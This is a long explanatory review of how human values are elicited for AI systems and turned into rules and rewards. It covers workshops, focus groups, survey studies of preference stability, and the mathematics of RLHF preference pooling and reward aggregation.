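The encyclopaedia's editors first discussed the chatbot in general terms. They worried that it would draw on outdated articles, and that its formal tone would not suit the young and non-academic readers who now make up most of the audience. They had a sense of the right tone but couldn't describe it precisely enough for anyone to implement.

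For the second workshop, each editor corrected three answers that a prototype had given to real users. Their corrections mainly revealed problems of content and structure. An answer about a form of neurodivergence was true but lacked the context needed to avoid reinforcing a prejudice. A user who asked about train departures got the history of the stations before learning that the chatbot couldn't help.

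The researchers then showed the editors four answers they had generated to provoke a reaction, including one in the style of a popular storyteller and one full of emojis. The editors found the information well chosen but disliked the tone. They objected to figurative language, assumptions about the reader and even addressing the reader as "you". One said that an encyclopaedia that tries to "crawl into the reader's head" is on shaky ground.

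Tone had come up twice before without anyone stating these limits, which suggests that the new material helped the editors recognise them. The editors had also been discussing the chatbot for longer by then, which may have helped too.

Enni and colleagues argue that the strict result reflects the institution's real values better than general discussion would. It may well reflect the editors' values, but the encyclopaedia's managers care at least as much about reaching younger and less educated readers, and nobody asked those readers. One editor thought it was fine to expect readers to put in some work, though a school pupil might disagree.

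The workshop produced five values and twelve rules. One value was respect for the reader's time and attention, and one rule was to open with a paragraph that summarises the answer. The chatbot now does this, avoids addressing the reader, and puts details further down. The developers achieved this without training the model, by giving it instructions and other context and limiting the form of its output. They chose these changes partly because the editors gave them high priority and partly because the available techniques suited them. A rule such as "avoid normative or emotional judgments" is harder to enforce with a template. Enni and colleagues give no figures for how often the chatbot follows the rules, and they acknowledge that management can override the rules without the editors' consent.

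### What the prompts left out

Bergman and colleagues used dialogues that were neither harmless nor grossly offensive, because they wanted to find out where participants drew the line. Experts on hateful speech suggested themes for each group. The researchers then had one chatbot try to provoke another, and picked ambiguous dialogues from the hundreds this produced. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, but after the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it says the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't judge this and referred the user to someone who could.

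The researchers wrote 38 rules from such comments. They compared these with the rules developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Some rules fell into more than one category, so the percentages are shares of all category labels in each set of rules.

| Category | Participants' rules | Developers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 31% to 73% |
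| Impartiality | 21% | 0% to 4% |
| Humility, such as admitting uncertainty | 13% | 0% to 5% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% to 8% |

The figures for impartiality exaggerate how much developers had overlooked, because the researchers put closely related concerns under different headings. They classed a participants' rule against prejudice towards ethnic or religious groups as impartiality, but classed freedom from discrimination in the rules for Claude and Llama 2 as respect for human rights. The participants' wish for a chatbot that admits what it doesn't know is a better example of something that developers had given little space.

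Privacy and other human rights, which the rules for Claude covered, never came up in the focus groups, unsurprisingly, since the dialogues were about offensive speech. *CALMA* (2025) also describes the dialogues as selected by researchers along pre-defined themes. Participants had a chance to widen the subject, though, because Bergman and colleagues asked each group in the first of its two sessions what the themes were missing, and used the answers to choose dialogues for the second.

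The weapons scenario was narrower still. An armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives, and it detects movement behind a rock. The drone could warn the soldiers, ask permission to attack, or attack automatically. In the other two options, it first identifies three opponents by facial recognition with 99% confidence, then either asks permission or attacks. Participants could reject all five options but couldn't suggest another.

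They then marked which of 16 values applied to each option. The researchers had already revised this list after other researchers pointed out missing values in a trial run, but the experts still named ten more, including accuracy, precaution, necessity, distinction (telling legitimate targets from civilians) and the mental health of the troops. Precaution, necessity and distinction are basic principles of the law of war. Verdiesen and Dignum mention all three in their own literature review, though they call distinction "discrimination".

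As with shortness of breath, researchers had left something familiar to anyone in the field off their list. Such gaps are easy to close. Ziegfeld and colleagues recommend that experts in the subject review the contributors before a workshop, and organizers can also include a blank card for anything missing.

The weapons experts ranked the options before and after discussing values. Both times they preferred the drone that only gives a warning. The only change in the group's order was that automatic attack after facial recognition moved ahead of automatic attack without it. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes people's views, but the evidence is weak. With 12 people, one or two revised rankings could swap two options, and most participants said they hadn't changed their rankings, or hadn't meant to.

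The reasons people gave are more informative. An expert in computer vision thought that 99% confidence was too uncertain to rely on, while military participants took it as a sign of reliability. They could all have endorsed the principle that the weapon must be reliable and still disagreed about whether it was. Verdiesen and Dignum left the norms and technical requirements to a later phase of their research.

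### Who names the values

TNO's colleagues found it hard to name values, so they told stories and gave examples instead. The facilitator suggested value terms for these and checked the terms with the participants where possible. The researchers categorised the remaining material afterwards. The people who photographed their daily lives in the study by Pommeranz and colleagues had also found it hard to name values.

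The choice of term can change the design. The researchers placed "judgement-free care" under fairness, which suggests giving smokers and non-smokers the same advice. The participant's remark about smokers who hide their habit also fits privacy, in which case the app might not ask about smoking, or trust, in which case the app should explain what it does with the answer. The facilitator also influenced the subject by asking, before the remark, whether the app should take smoking into account.

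A value that the facilitator names may still be the participant's own. People can resent being judged but have no word for the feeling, and a good facilitator helps them express it. However, accepting a suggested word is easier than objecting to it in front of a group, so a participant's agreement is weak evidence that the word fits.

Researchers can still influence which values participants name when no facilitator leads the conversation. For *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023), 17 people typed their ideas onto virtual sticky notes in an online session. The session was anonymous, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague, and the participants named 51 values. But the researchers had supplied a list of examples from the literature, and they acknowledge that this partly explains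 why some of the values resemble published AI principles.

They had also begun by asking about threats to Australia. Participants often mentioned climate change, and later listed the protection of marine life among the important values for an underwater mine-clearing vessel. Few people in the public surveys mentioned the environment. The difference may come from the opening question, or from the fires and floods that Australia had recently suffered.

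Researchers can at least make their influence on the rules visible. In *STELA*, two researchers each wrote rules from their own notes, then kept any rule that either had found. When a participant complained that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", for instance, they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept the original quotations, and outside experts checked the rules against them. The participants did not write the rules, although they could have said whether a rule captured what they meant.

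The encyclopaedia's editors had more control. When they edited the four provocative answers, they had to justify every change by pointing to an entry on their list of values and rules. If no entry supported a change they considered necessary, they amended the list. This tested the wording on real editing decisions while they could still correct it. The clinic with the note-writing model could do the same with a draft principle about sensitive details. It could give patients the principle and some sample notes, and ask them to cross out whatever the principle excludes. If Ana wants to remove a remark that the principle allows, the wording needs revising.

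Participants can also supply the situations discussed in a workshop. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) built a workshop around users' diaries of misalignment, meaning occasions when an AI system's behaviour conflicted with their values. The discussion therefore depends less on situations that researchers thought of, although people can only record conflicts they notice.

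### What a few people can establish

One person can show that a list has a gap, provided that the list existed beforehand and others can check the person's reason. A single patient could have told TNO's researchers that their cards lacked shortness of breath, and they could have confirmed in any COPD textbook that it matters. Researchers can also learn from the reason what to correct, which in this case was the use of general measures of well-being for a disease in which breathing is a bigger problem than pain.

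Three people can't show how common a view is. If only 37% of health professionals wanted the most cautious advice to prevail, three picked at random would still all want it about 5% of the time (0.37³), so a unanimous group can still hold a minority view. Small groups also miss many concerns. If one professional in five has a particular concern, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that none of the three has it.

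Both calculations assume that the participants are a random sample and answer independently. TNO recruited its health professionals through its own networks, and they made their decisions together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate answers would be. Their jobs may also have influenced their answers, since professionals who might be blamed for a missed flare-up have a reason to prefer caution, while a patient tired of appointments might accept more risk.

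The results from *STELA* have a somewhat broader basis, because all four communities wanted accurate information with sources and objected to assumptions about the user. But the participants all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and the researchers chose the communities because of their history of marginalisation. Bergman and colleagues suggest that this history may explain the emphasis on impartiality.

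Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia planned to combine the two methods. They used the values from their group session to design a survey in which members of the public choose features for a military system within a fictional budget. Spending on a feature that protects one value leaves less for the others, so people have to show what they would give up. The survey had not yet been run when they described it. It could measure support for the values that 17 people had thought of, but it would need its own version of the blank card to find any they had missed.

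## Whether people's answers hold across question formats and over time

A patient may tell an interviewer that discretion matters most to her, and a week later choose the more detailed of two notes. Developers then have to decide which answer to use, and whether she had a settled view before anyone asked. Most surveys and workshops can't reveal such changes, because researchers ask each person only once and in one way.

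### Stated priorities and rewarded responses

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in an AI model with how they rated chatbots' responses. The data came from PRISM, the survey whose written wishes Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed. In late 2023, participants marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how important it was that a model be factual, helpful, fluent, safe and creative, cover several viewpoints, and reflect their own values. Helpfulness averaged 90, while reflecting their values averaged lowest, at 54. Participants then held a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

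Chen and colleagues asked whether people who gave an attribute high priority also rewarded it more. They let its weight in a person's ratings depend on her stated priority:

weight = β + γ × stated priority

If γ is zero, stated priorities give no information about how much an attribute counts. The average γ across the seven attributes depended on how the researchers measured them.

| Measure of an attribute | For factuality, for example | Average γ |
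|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match the survey question | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A weighted mix of 12 text features | The mix that best predicts how factual people find a response | 0.33 |
| Other participants' opinion of the model that wrote the response | How factual they found that model | 0.85 |

The link is clear with the third measure, though still small on a 100-point scale. A researcher using only the first measure might have concluded that people don't know what they want.

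Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, which can overlap. People may lack insight into what sways them. The text features may not capture what people mean by a word like "helpful". The third measure may do better only because it averages many opinions, or because some models are better at everything. Finally, what people want may depend on the request, in which case no single list of priorities could match their ratings.

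The second explanation is well supported, since most of the text features were barely related to how participants themselves perceived the responses. General quality can't fully explain the result either, because the effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute (−0.06, against 0.93 for the right one when they tested this measure alone). But models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the others, and participants had judged the attributes only for the response they liked best, so averaging and selection may still account for part of the result. The researchers also added the comparison of measures after writing their analysis plan.

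Response length, which the survey hadn't covered, had the strongest influence on ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, other things equal. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, so someone could sincerely say she chose the most informative answer even though its length had contributed to that impression.

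Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even in later conversations, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict that difference. Developers may therefore learn more by asking a patient whether a particular sentence belongs in her note than by asking her how important privacy is, which is a point in favour of scenarios.

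Knowing more about a person barely improved predictions of their ratings. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ranked 65.8% of response pairs correctly. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled ratings added 1.11. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PRISM-X*, when they invited 530 of the participants back two years later for a blind comparison of models. Participants liked a model trained on their own ratings only marginally more than one trained on everyone's. Six conversations may be too few to learn what one person wants, so these results don't show that people all want the same thing.

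Values are also a minor reason for preferring a response. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the explanations PRISM participants gave in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

Yao and colleagues also recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a short version of the Portrait Value Questionnaire and later ranked the values that mattered in specific situations. For pairs of values, the order in the questionnaire matched the later ranking about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction on questions about law and social justice, but far below it on questions about personal life choices. A language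 model matched participants' chosen values to the ten in the questionnaire, and any mistakes it made would pull the 53% towards chance. Still, one would expect a reversal between topics if people hold several values and rank them differently depending on the situation.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave nearly random answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on decision-making, notably by Paul Slovic, showed that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they may choose A over B but score B higher when they rate each option separately.

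In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these findings to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference labels to train models. They argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer, illustrated here with PRISM participants who scored the same response differently on different occasions.

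| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no view but has to answer | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
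| Measurement artifact: something went wrong with the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, though it may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is good scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The researchers found 44 such cases with a gap of at least 15 points, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. The high count of non-attitudes partly follows from the definition, because the researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by content, reasoning that nobody has a real view about a greeting. Some gaps may also reflect what else was on screen, since PRISM participants saw up to three other responses next to the one they were rating. A bland greeting might reasonably earn 100 beside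 bad replies and 10 beside better ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether answers are consistent: repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. They tested rewording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The test used only three such pairs.

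None of these checks detects when people use the same word to mean different things, as long as each person uses it consistently. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A patient who thinks of privacy as control over her file could pass every check and still be misread by a developer who thinks of it as secrecy.

Inconsistent answers can change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of prompts. But consistency doesn't prove that someone has a genuine view, since a person who marks everything close to 100 will look very consistent and one who thinks hard about each case may not. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters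 produces a better reward model.

The usual reply is that inconsistencies cancel out with enough labels. A rater who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference, which a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but not when ratings vary with the wording. In that case, more labels with the same wording would repeat the error.

### Asking the same question again

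Kidney allocation allows a stricter test, because every question forces a trade-off and researchers can repeat it exactly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, their capacity for work and their weight. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered. The researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions.

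In the three cases where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time. In the three controversial cases, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer about 41% of the time, so most people were far from guessing. But only five of the 52 participants answered all six questions the same way every time.

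These percentages understate how often a second survey would contradict the first. If a person departs from her usual choice with probability p, the chance that any two of her answers differ is:

2p(1 − p)

With p at 14%, that is 24%.

People reversed themselves most often when their other answers implied that the two patients were almost equally deserving. Haste doesn't explain the reversals. In the controversial cases, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and when asked to confirm their choices, they took back fewer than 2%.

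That makes the instability less worrying for value elicitation. Suppose a man firmly believes that both waiting time and years of life gained should count. If he must choose between a patient who has waited longer and one who would gain more years, he may choose differently on different days without changing his mind about either value. Developers could safely record both considerations, but a single choice of his would be a poor basis for a rule about which should take priority.

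Some people do seem to change how much each consideration counts. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study and analysed answers from 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew.

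They then trained models to predict each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the 147 for whom both were stable. Predictions for the unstable group also usually got worse as time passed after the session used for training.

Many of the people with steady answers relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers should prefer the early answers if this was due to fatigue, but the later ones if people were working out what they thought. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons. Both kidney studies lasted about two weeks and asked members of the public about imaginary patients, so they provide little evidence of how views change over years or how transplant doctors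 would answer.

### Imagined and real choices

Someone can also give researchers the same answer every time and then do something else. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each and told them they could spend it to spare another person a series of electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, spending £1 prevented the shock and spending less reduced it. Participants could multiply whatever they had left by up to ten. They had met the other person and believed that the recorded video of the shocks was live. All of them kept some of the money, £12.52 on average.

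Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. They expected to keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep any money. Of 88 others who heard about the experiment, 74% wrongly predicted that participants would be kinder when the shocks were real.

More detail brought imagined choices closer to real ones. With a longer description, people said they would keep more money, and they said they would keep still more when they went through the decisions round by round. In the most elaborate version, they met the other person and felt a sample shock, and only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. Their choices didn't differ detectably from the real ones, although just 15 people took part in this version. A one-line scenario about a medical file may likewise be a poor guide to what patients would do in a consulting room.

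In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked people about imaginary cases of sacrificing one person to save several. Participants then had to choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it, without knowing that the shocks were fake. Their earlier answers did not predict what they did, but did predict how they felt and thought about the decision. A separate group, who only imagined the mice, were twice as likely to spare the single mouse as those who faced the choice.

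Bialek (2019) rejects the conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little. Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that people's earlier answers to imagined dilemmas did predict their choices in the imagined version. The study did not detect a link between those answers and what people did in the real version, though it would have had a 97% chance of detecting one that was equally strong.

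The imagined answers can still be useful to developers. Someone who kept £12 while another person received shocks may still believe that this was wrong, and would probably not want an AI system to copy it. What people endorse may therefore be a better guide to how a system should behave than what they do, but their actual behaviour matters more when a design depends on it. For example, if doctors at the clinic say they would check every note before signing it, the clinic should find out whether they still do so when the waiting room is full.

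### Values inferred from conversation

Researchers can avoid direct questions by having a language model infer people's values from ordinary conversation. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) recruited 20 people, aged 23 on average, who chatted for about a month with a bot called Day. Its instructions were to act as a curious friend, with no mention of values. A model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a 57-question version of the Portrait Value Questionnaire.

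The model's results agreed moderately with people's own (a Spearman correlation of 0.58). When participants compared the two value profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred their own and five preferred the model's. Of those five, one realised she had misread several questions on the questionnaire, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale. A questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard for judging the model.

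By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Several enjoyed seeing connections they hadn't noticed, but one compared Day to a friend who had secretly been taking notes, and 17 worried about companies building such profiles.

When people recognise themselves in a model's description, that is weak evidence that the description is right. Participants also rated answers that a model had written in their name, from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"). Answers based on their conversations averaged 77, but answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged 51, partly because they were agreeable and general enough to fit almost anyone.

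The model also tended to give low ratings to values that people hadn't mentioned. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6 on the questionnaire, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it to Day. After reading this explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues consider this an example of automation bias, in which people trust a machine's conclusion over their own judgement. In the same way, a patient who takes confidentiality for granted might not mention it, and could then agree with a profile that says it doesn't matter to her.

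### Reflection or suggestion

Another participant in the study had rated caring for nature 5, while the model gave her a 2. She thought the lower score was fair because she cares about nature but does little to protect it. She may have learned something about herself, while the man may only have given in to a fluent argument, but an observer would see only that both moved towards the model's score.

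Defenders of scenario methods can reply that a person's first reaction is no more their real view than a later one. A patient who has never wondered who reads her file has no settled opinion to report. With a scenario, she can learn what could happen and take time to consider it, and the view she forms is still hers. If so, developers should prefer her later answer, much as Keswani and colleagues would prefer the later choices of people who were still forming their views. But a one-sided story can also produce a new and confident answer.

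An experiment with opposing stories could help to separate considered views from reactions to a particular story. Half of the clinic's patients would first read about Ana, whose physiotherapist learns about her drinking and her marriage, and the other half about a man who nearly dies because a doctor couldn't see a remark about alcohol. Each group would then read the other story. Suppose that after one story, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second want to hide such remarks. If both groups end up near 60% after reading both stories, people have probably weighed the two risks. If each group sides with whichever story it read last, the answers mostly reflect the stories' influence.

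The researchers would then wait a month and ask the patients to judge notes about other sensitive subjects, such as debt or an abortion, without showing them a story. A patient who had formed a view should be able to apply it to these cases and explain it in her own words. Giving the same answer a month later would prove little by itself, since she might just remember a vivid story. The researchers could also give some patients a well-written but bad argument against their view and see whether they reject it. Finally, the clinic could let patients choose who sees their own files, which would test their views on a real decision.

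None of the scenario-prompt studies described so far has tested its participants in this way. They can show that a scenario changed people's answers, but not whether people would still stand by those answers after hearing the arguments against them.

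## What theory says is lost between a stated value and a reward

Even if the clinic's patients have heard both stories, weighed them and settled on a view, the model that writes their notes may not reflect it. Some of the reasons come from the mathematics of preference training and others from the limits of what written rules can settle, so developers can foresee them before training.

### Pooling people who disagree

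Say that 70% of judges prefer note A, which leaves out Ana's remark about drinking, and 30% prefer note B, which keeps it. The reward model fits these labels best when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, which gives:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

At this point, anyone can still recover the minority's share by converting 0.85 back to 70%. The policy step then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(0.85/β), or (7/3)^(1/β). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either note. If β is 0.1, the trained model favours A by (7/3)^10, or about 4,780 to 1. With β at 1, the split stays at 70 to 30.

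Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, a 30% minority has almost no influence on what the ideal trained model writes, even though the reward model recorded the minority's size correctly.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the starting model also affects the result of training. In the earlier example, the clinic's starting model left the remark out of only 1% of notes. The table gives the share of notes that omit the remark after training when 70% of labels favour omitting it.

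| Starting model omits the remark in | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of notes | 70% | 99.98% |
| 1% of notes | 2% | 98% |

With a starting share of 1% and β at 1, the majority loses. A β of about 0.16 would bring that row to 70%, but starting odds differ between questions, and developers normally use the same β for all of them. Lopsided odds are common. When Xiao and colleagues compared random pairs of responses from Meta's Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove its cause.

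Both groups of researchers propose changing the penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its responses varied. Slocum and colleagues weight these two effects separately, with α for variety and β for closeness. The trained odds then equal the starting odds raised to the power β/α, times (7/3)^(1/α). With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the model that began by omitting the remark from 1% of notes would omit it from about 60%, which is much nearer to what the judges wanted.

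These changes can reduce the quality of the text. In tests on a small model, Slocum and colleagues got the best results between the usual setting and the proportional one. When Xiao and colleagues first tried a penalty that ignored the starting model, one small model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. They then applied the new penalty only to responses that were plausible under the starting model. This kept the text natural and brought the trained models 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard training did.

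Whether a model should reproduce a 70 to 30 split depends on the task. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where a reader may benefit from seeing several views. But if the model omitted such remarks from a random 70% of medical notes, a patient would get the note she wanted 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 70% if the model always followed the majority. Some disagreement is also error. Raters disagree about 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, probably in large part because of random noise, which favouring the majority helps to filter out.

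With more than two responses, pooling can change which one wins. Suppose 60 patients prefer that notes omit the remark, with showing it only to prescribers second and showing it to everyone last. Another 40 rank "prescribers only" first, "everyone" second and omission last. If the labels compare each pair of notes equally often, "prescribers only" wins 70% of its comparisons on average, omission 60% and "everyone" 20%. The reward model therefore scores "prescribers only" highest, although 60 of the 100 patients prefer omission to it.

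*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted in this way ranks responses by their Borda count, an election rule that scores each option by its average success against the alternatives. Here the rule finds a reasonable compromise. But if the developers had never sampled a note that shows the remark to everyone, omission would have won by 60 to 40, so the result depends on an option that no patient ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that alignment already uses a voting rule, often one that nobody deliberately chose.

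*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, which would show where people disagree. Developers could also fit a separate reward model for each group of patients, or give the model each patient's own wishes along with the recording. Separate models would each have fewer labels to train on, and someone has to decide which groups get one. If the same note has to serve everybody, someone also has to combine the rewards into a single reward, and the obvious way to do that has a weakness.

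### Rules that a weighted sum can't express

Many sensible rules for combining rewards don't simply give each one a weight and add them up, although that is the obvious method. For example, health professionals chose a rule for the lung disease app under which the most cautious advice prevails.

Suppose an app grades breathlessness and fever from 0 to 2. A patient should see a doctor if either symptom is at level 2, but not if both are at level 1. A developer tries to express this as a score, a × breathlessness + b × fever, and the app advises seeing a doctor when the score reaches a threshold t. The rule requires:

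- 2a ≥ t, for a patient with severe breathlessness and no fever
- 2b ≥ t, for a patient with a high fever and no breathlessness
- a + b < t, for a patient with both symptoms at level 1

Adding the first two lines and halving the result gives a + b ≥ t, which contradicts the third, so no choice of weights and threshold can satisfy all three.

A nonlinear reward model has no such limit. It can compare the higher of the two levels with 2, and a neural network can learn such a function. But the network needs training cases in which the two levels differ. If breathlessness and fever were equally severe in every case, a plain sum with a threshold of 3 would fit the labels perfectly. An app that used this sum would tell a patient with severe breathlessness and no fever to stay at home.

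Developers can write the rule out instead of having a network learn it, but each readable form suits some rules better than others. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied this with principles that a language model had inferred from preference labels. Each principle voted for one of two responses, and the paper compared ways of combining the votes. One was a decision tree, which applies one test at a time until it reaches an answer.

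A tree needs only 32 end points to express "any severe symptom" for 31 symptoms. Clifford and colleagues prove that it needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles (for odd d), which is 32,768 for 31 principles. To reproduce a priority list of 31 principles, in which the first relevant principle decides, it needs only 63. Requiring a small tree therefore tends to produce a rule in which a few principles decide everything, whether or not people's values work that way.

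On new pairs of responses, small decision trees predicted 58% of people's choices, majority voting 61%, and a language model that read the same list 65%. Some of the language model's advantage probably came from criteria that weren't on the list. When the researchers rewrote the principles to be clearer and more widely applicable, majority voting predicted 65% and the language model 66%, so much of the apparent need for a more complicated rule was due to poor wording.

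### One label, several reasons

As the "glooben" example showed, a label doesn't reveal why a judge made a choice, and more labels of the same kind don't solve the problem.

Imagine 1,000 pairs of notes in which the discreet note is always the shorter one, and patients always choose it. A reward model that scores notes only for brevity fits these labels exactly as well as one that scores them only for discretion. The labels give no basis for choosing between the two models, and 10,000 more such pairs wouldn't help. The models' preferences differ only when a long note leaves out what Ana said in confidence and a short one includes it. If the discreet note had been the longer one in 50 of the pairs, those 50 would have done more to distinguish the models than the other 950 combined.

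Principles inferred from labels have the same weakness. Clifford and colleagues found that different ways of generating principles could produce lists that predicted people's choices equally well but differed considerably in content. A list that predicts people's choices is therefore weak evidence of why they made them.

Developers can deal with this by designing pairs that differ in only one respect, or by asking judges to write down their reasons. Designed pairs work only for confusions that someone has thought of. Written reasons take judges time to produce, and they can be sincere but mistaken, as when PRISM participants took longer answers to be more factual. Bell and colleagues built their principles partly from such reasons, and they accept that several lists of principles may still explain the same data.

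Annotators' reasons also cover only what distinguished the two responses. Bell and colleagues counted keywords in annotators' reasons and in general statements about how AI should behave. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons but 11.5% of the statements, and words related to safety in 2.5% and 10.7%. The people and tasks differed between the two sets, so the gap isn't a precise measure, but an annotator comparing two polite replies has little occasion to mention discrimination. Developers therefore need general statements as well as reasons, and they still have to work out what a general statement requires in a particular case.

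### Principles that leave room for discretion

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses the term alignment discretion for the freedom that annotators, human or machine, have in deciding which response better follows a set of principles. In the paper's example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and the model should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. Depending on which principle they put first, annotators may prefer a response that mentions a possible brain tumour, one that cheerfully sends the user to a doctor, or one that recommends sleep, and all of them could say they had followed the principles.

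The researchers classify a set of principles as in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if they favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either. To measure how often each case occurs, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up principles with members of the public, and had GPT-4o apply each one to pairs of responses from two public safety datasets. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

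Human judges went against a consensus 29% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14% of the time in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as misreading or ignoring the text, and observes that the principles people enforce can differ considerably from those written down. Both descriptions seem too harsh, because the judges had never seen these 21 principles and Anthropic had largely let its judges use their own idea of what was harmful. A consensus could also rest on a single principle, as interpreted by GPT-4o. Some of the judges may have cared about something that wasn't on the list.

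Conflicts between principles are more informative. Buyl and colleagues treated each one as a match, won by the principle that agreed with the judge, and ranked the principles by the results. In Anthropic's data, the judges gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness and free speech, but no principle won every time. Reward models trained on the judges' labels learned similar priorities, but ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the judges.

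The language models trained with those reward models did much worse. One ranked 71% of the pairs differently from the judges, and the other 44%. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half. Before this training, the models had differed from the judges on 69% and 39% of the pairs, so the training brought neither closer to the judges. However, the researchers measured this by asking the models which of two responses was better, and a model's answers to that question may not match the responses it writes.

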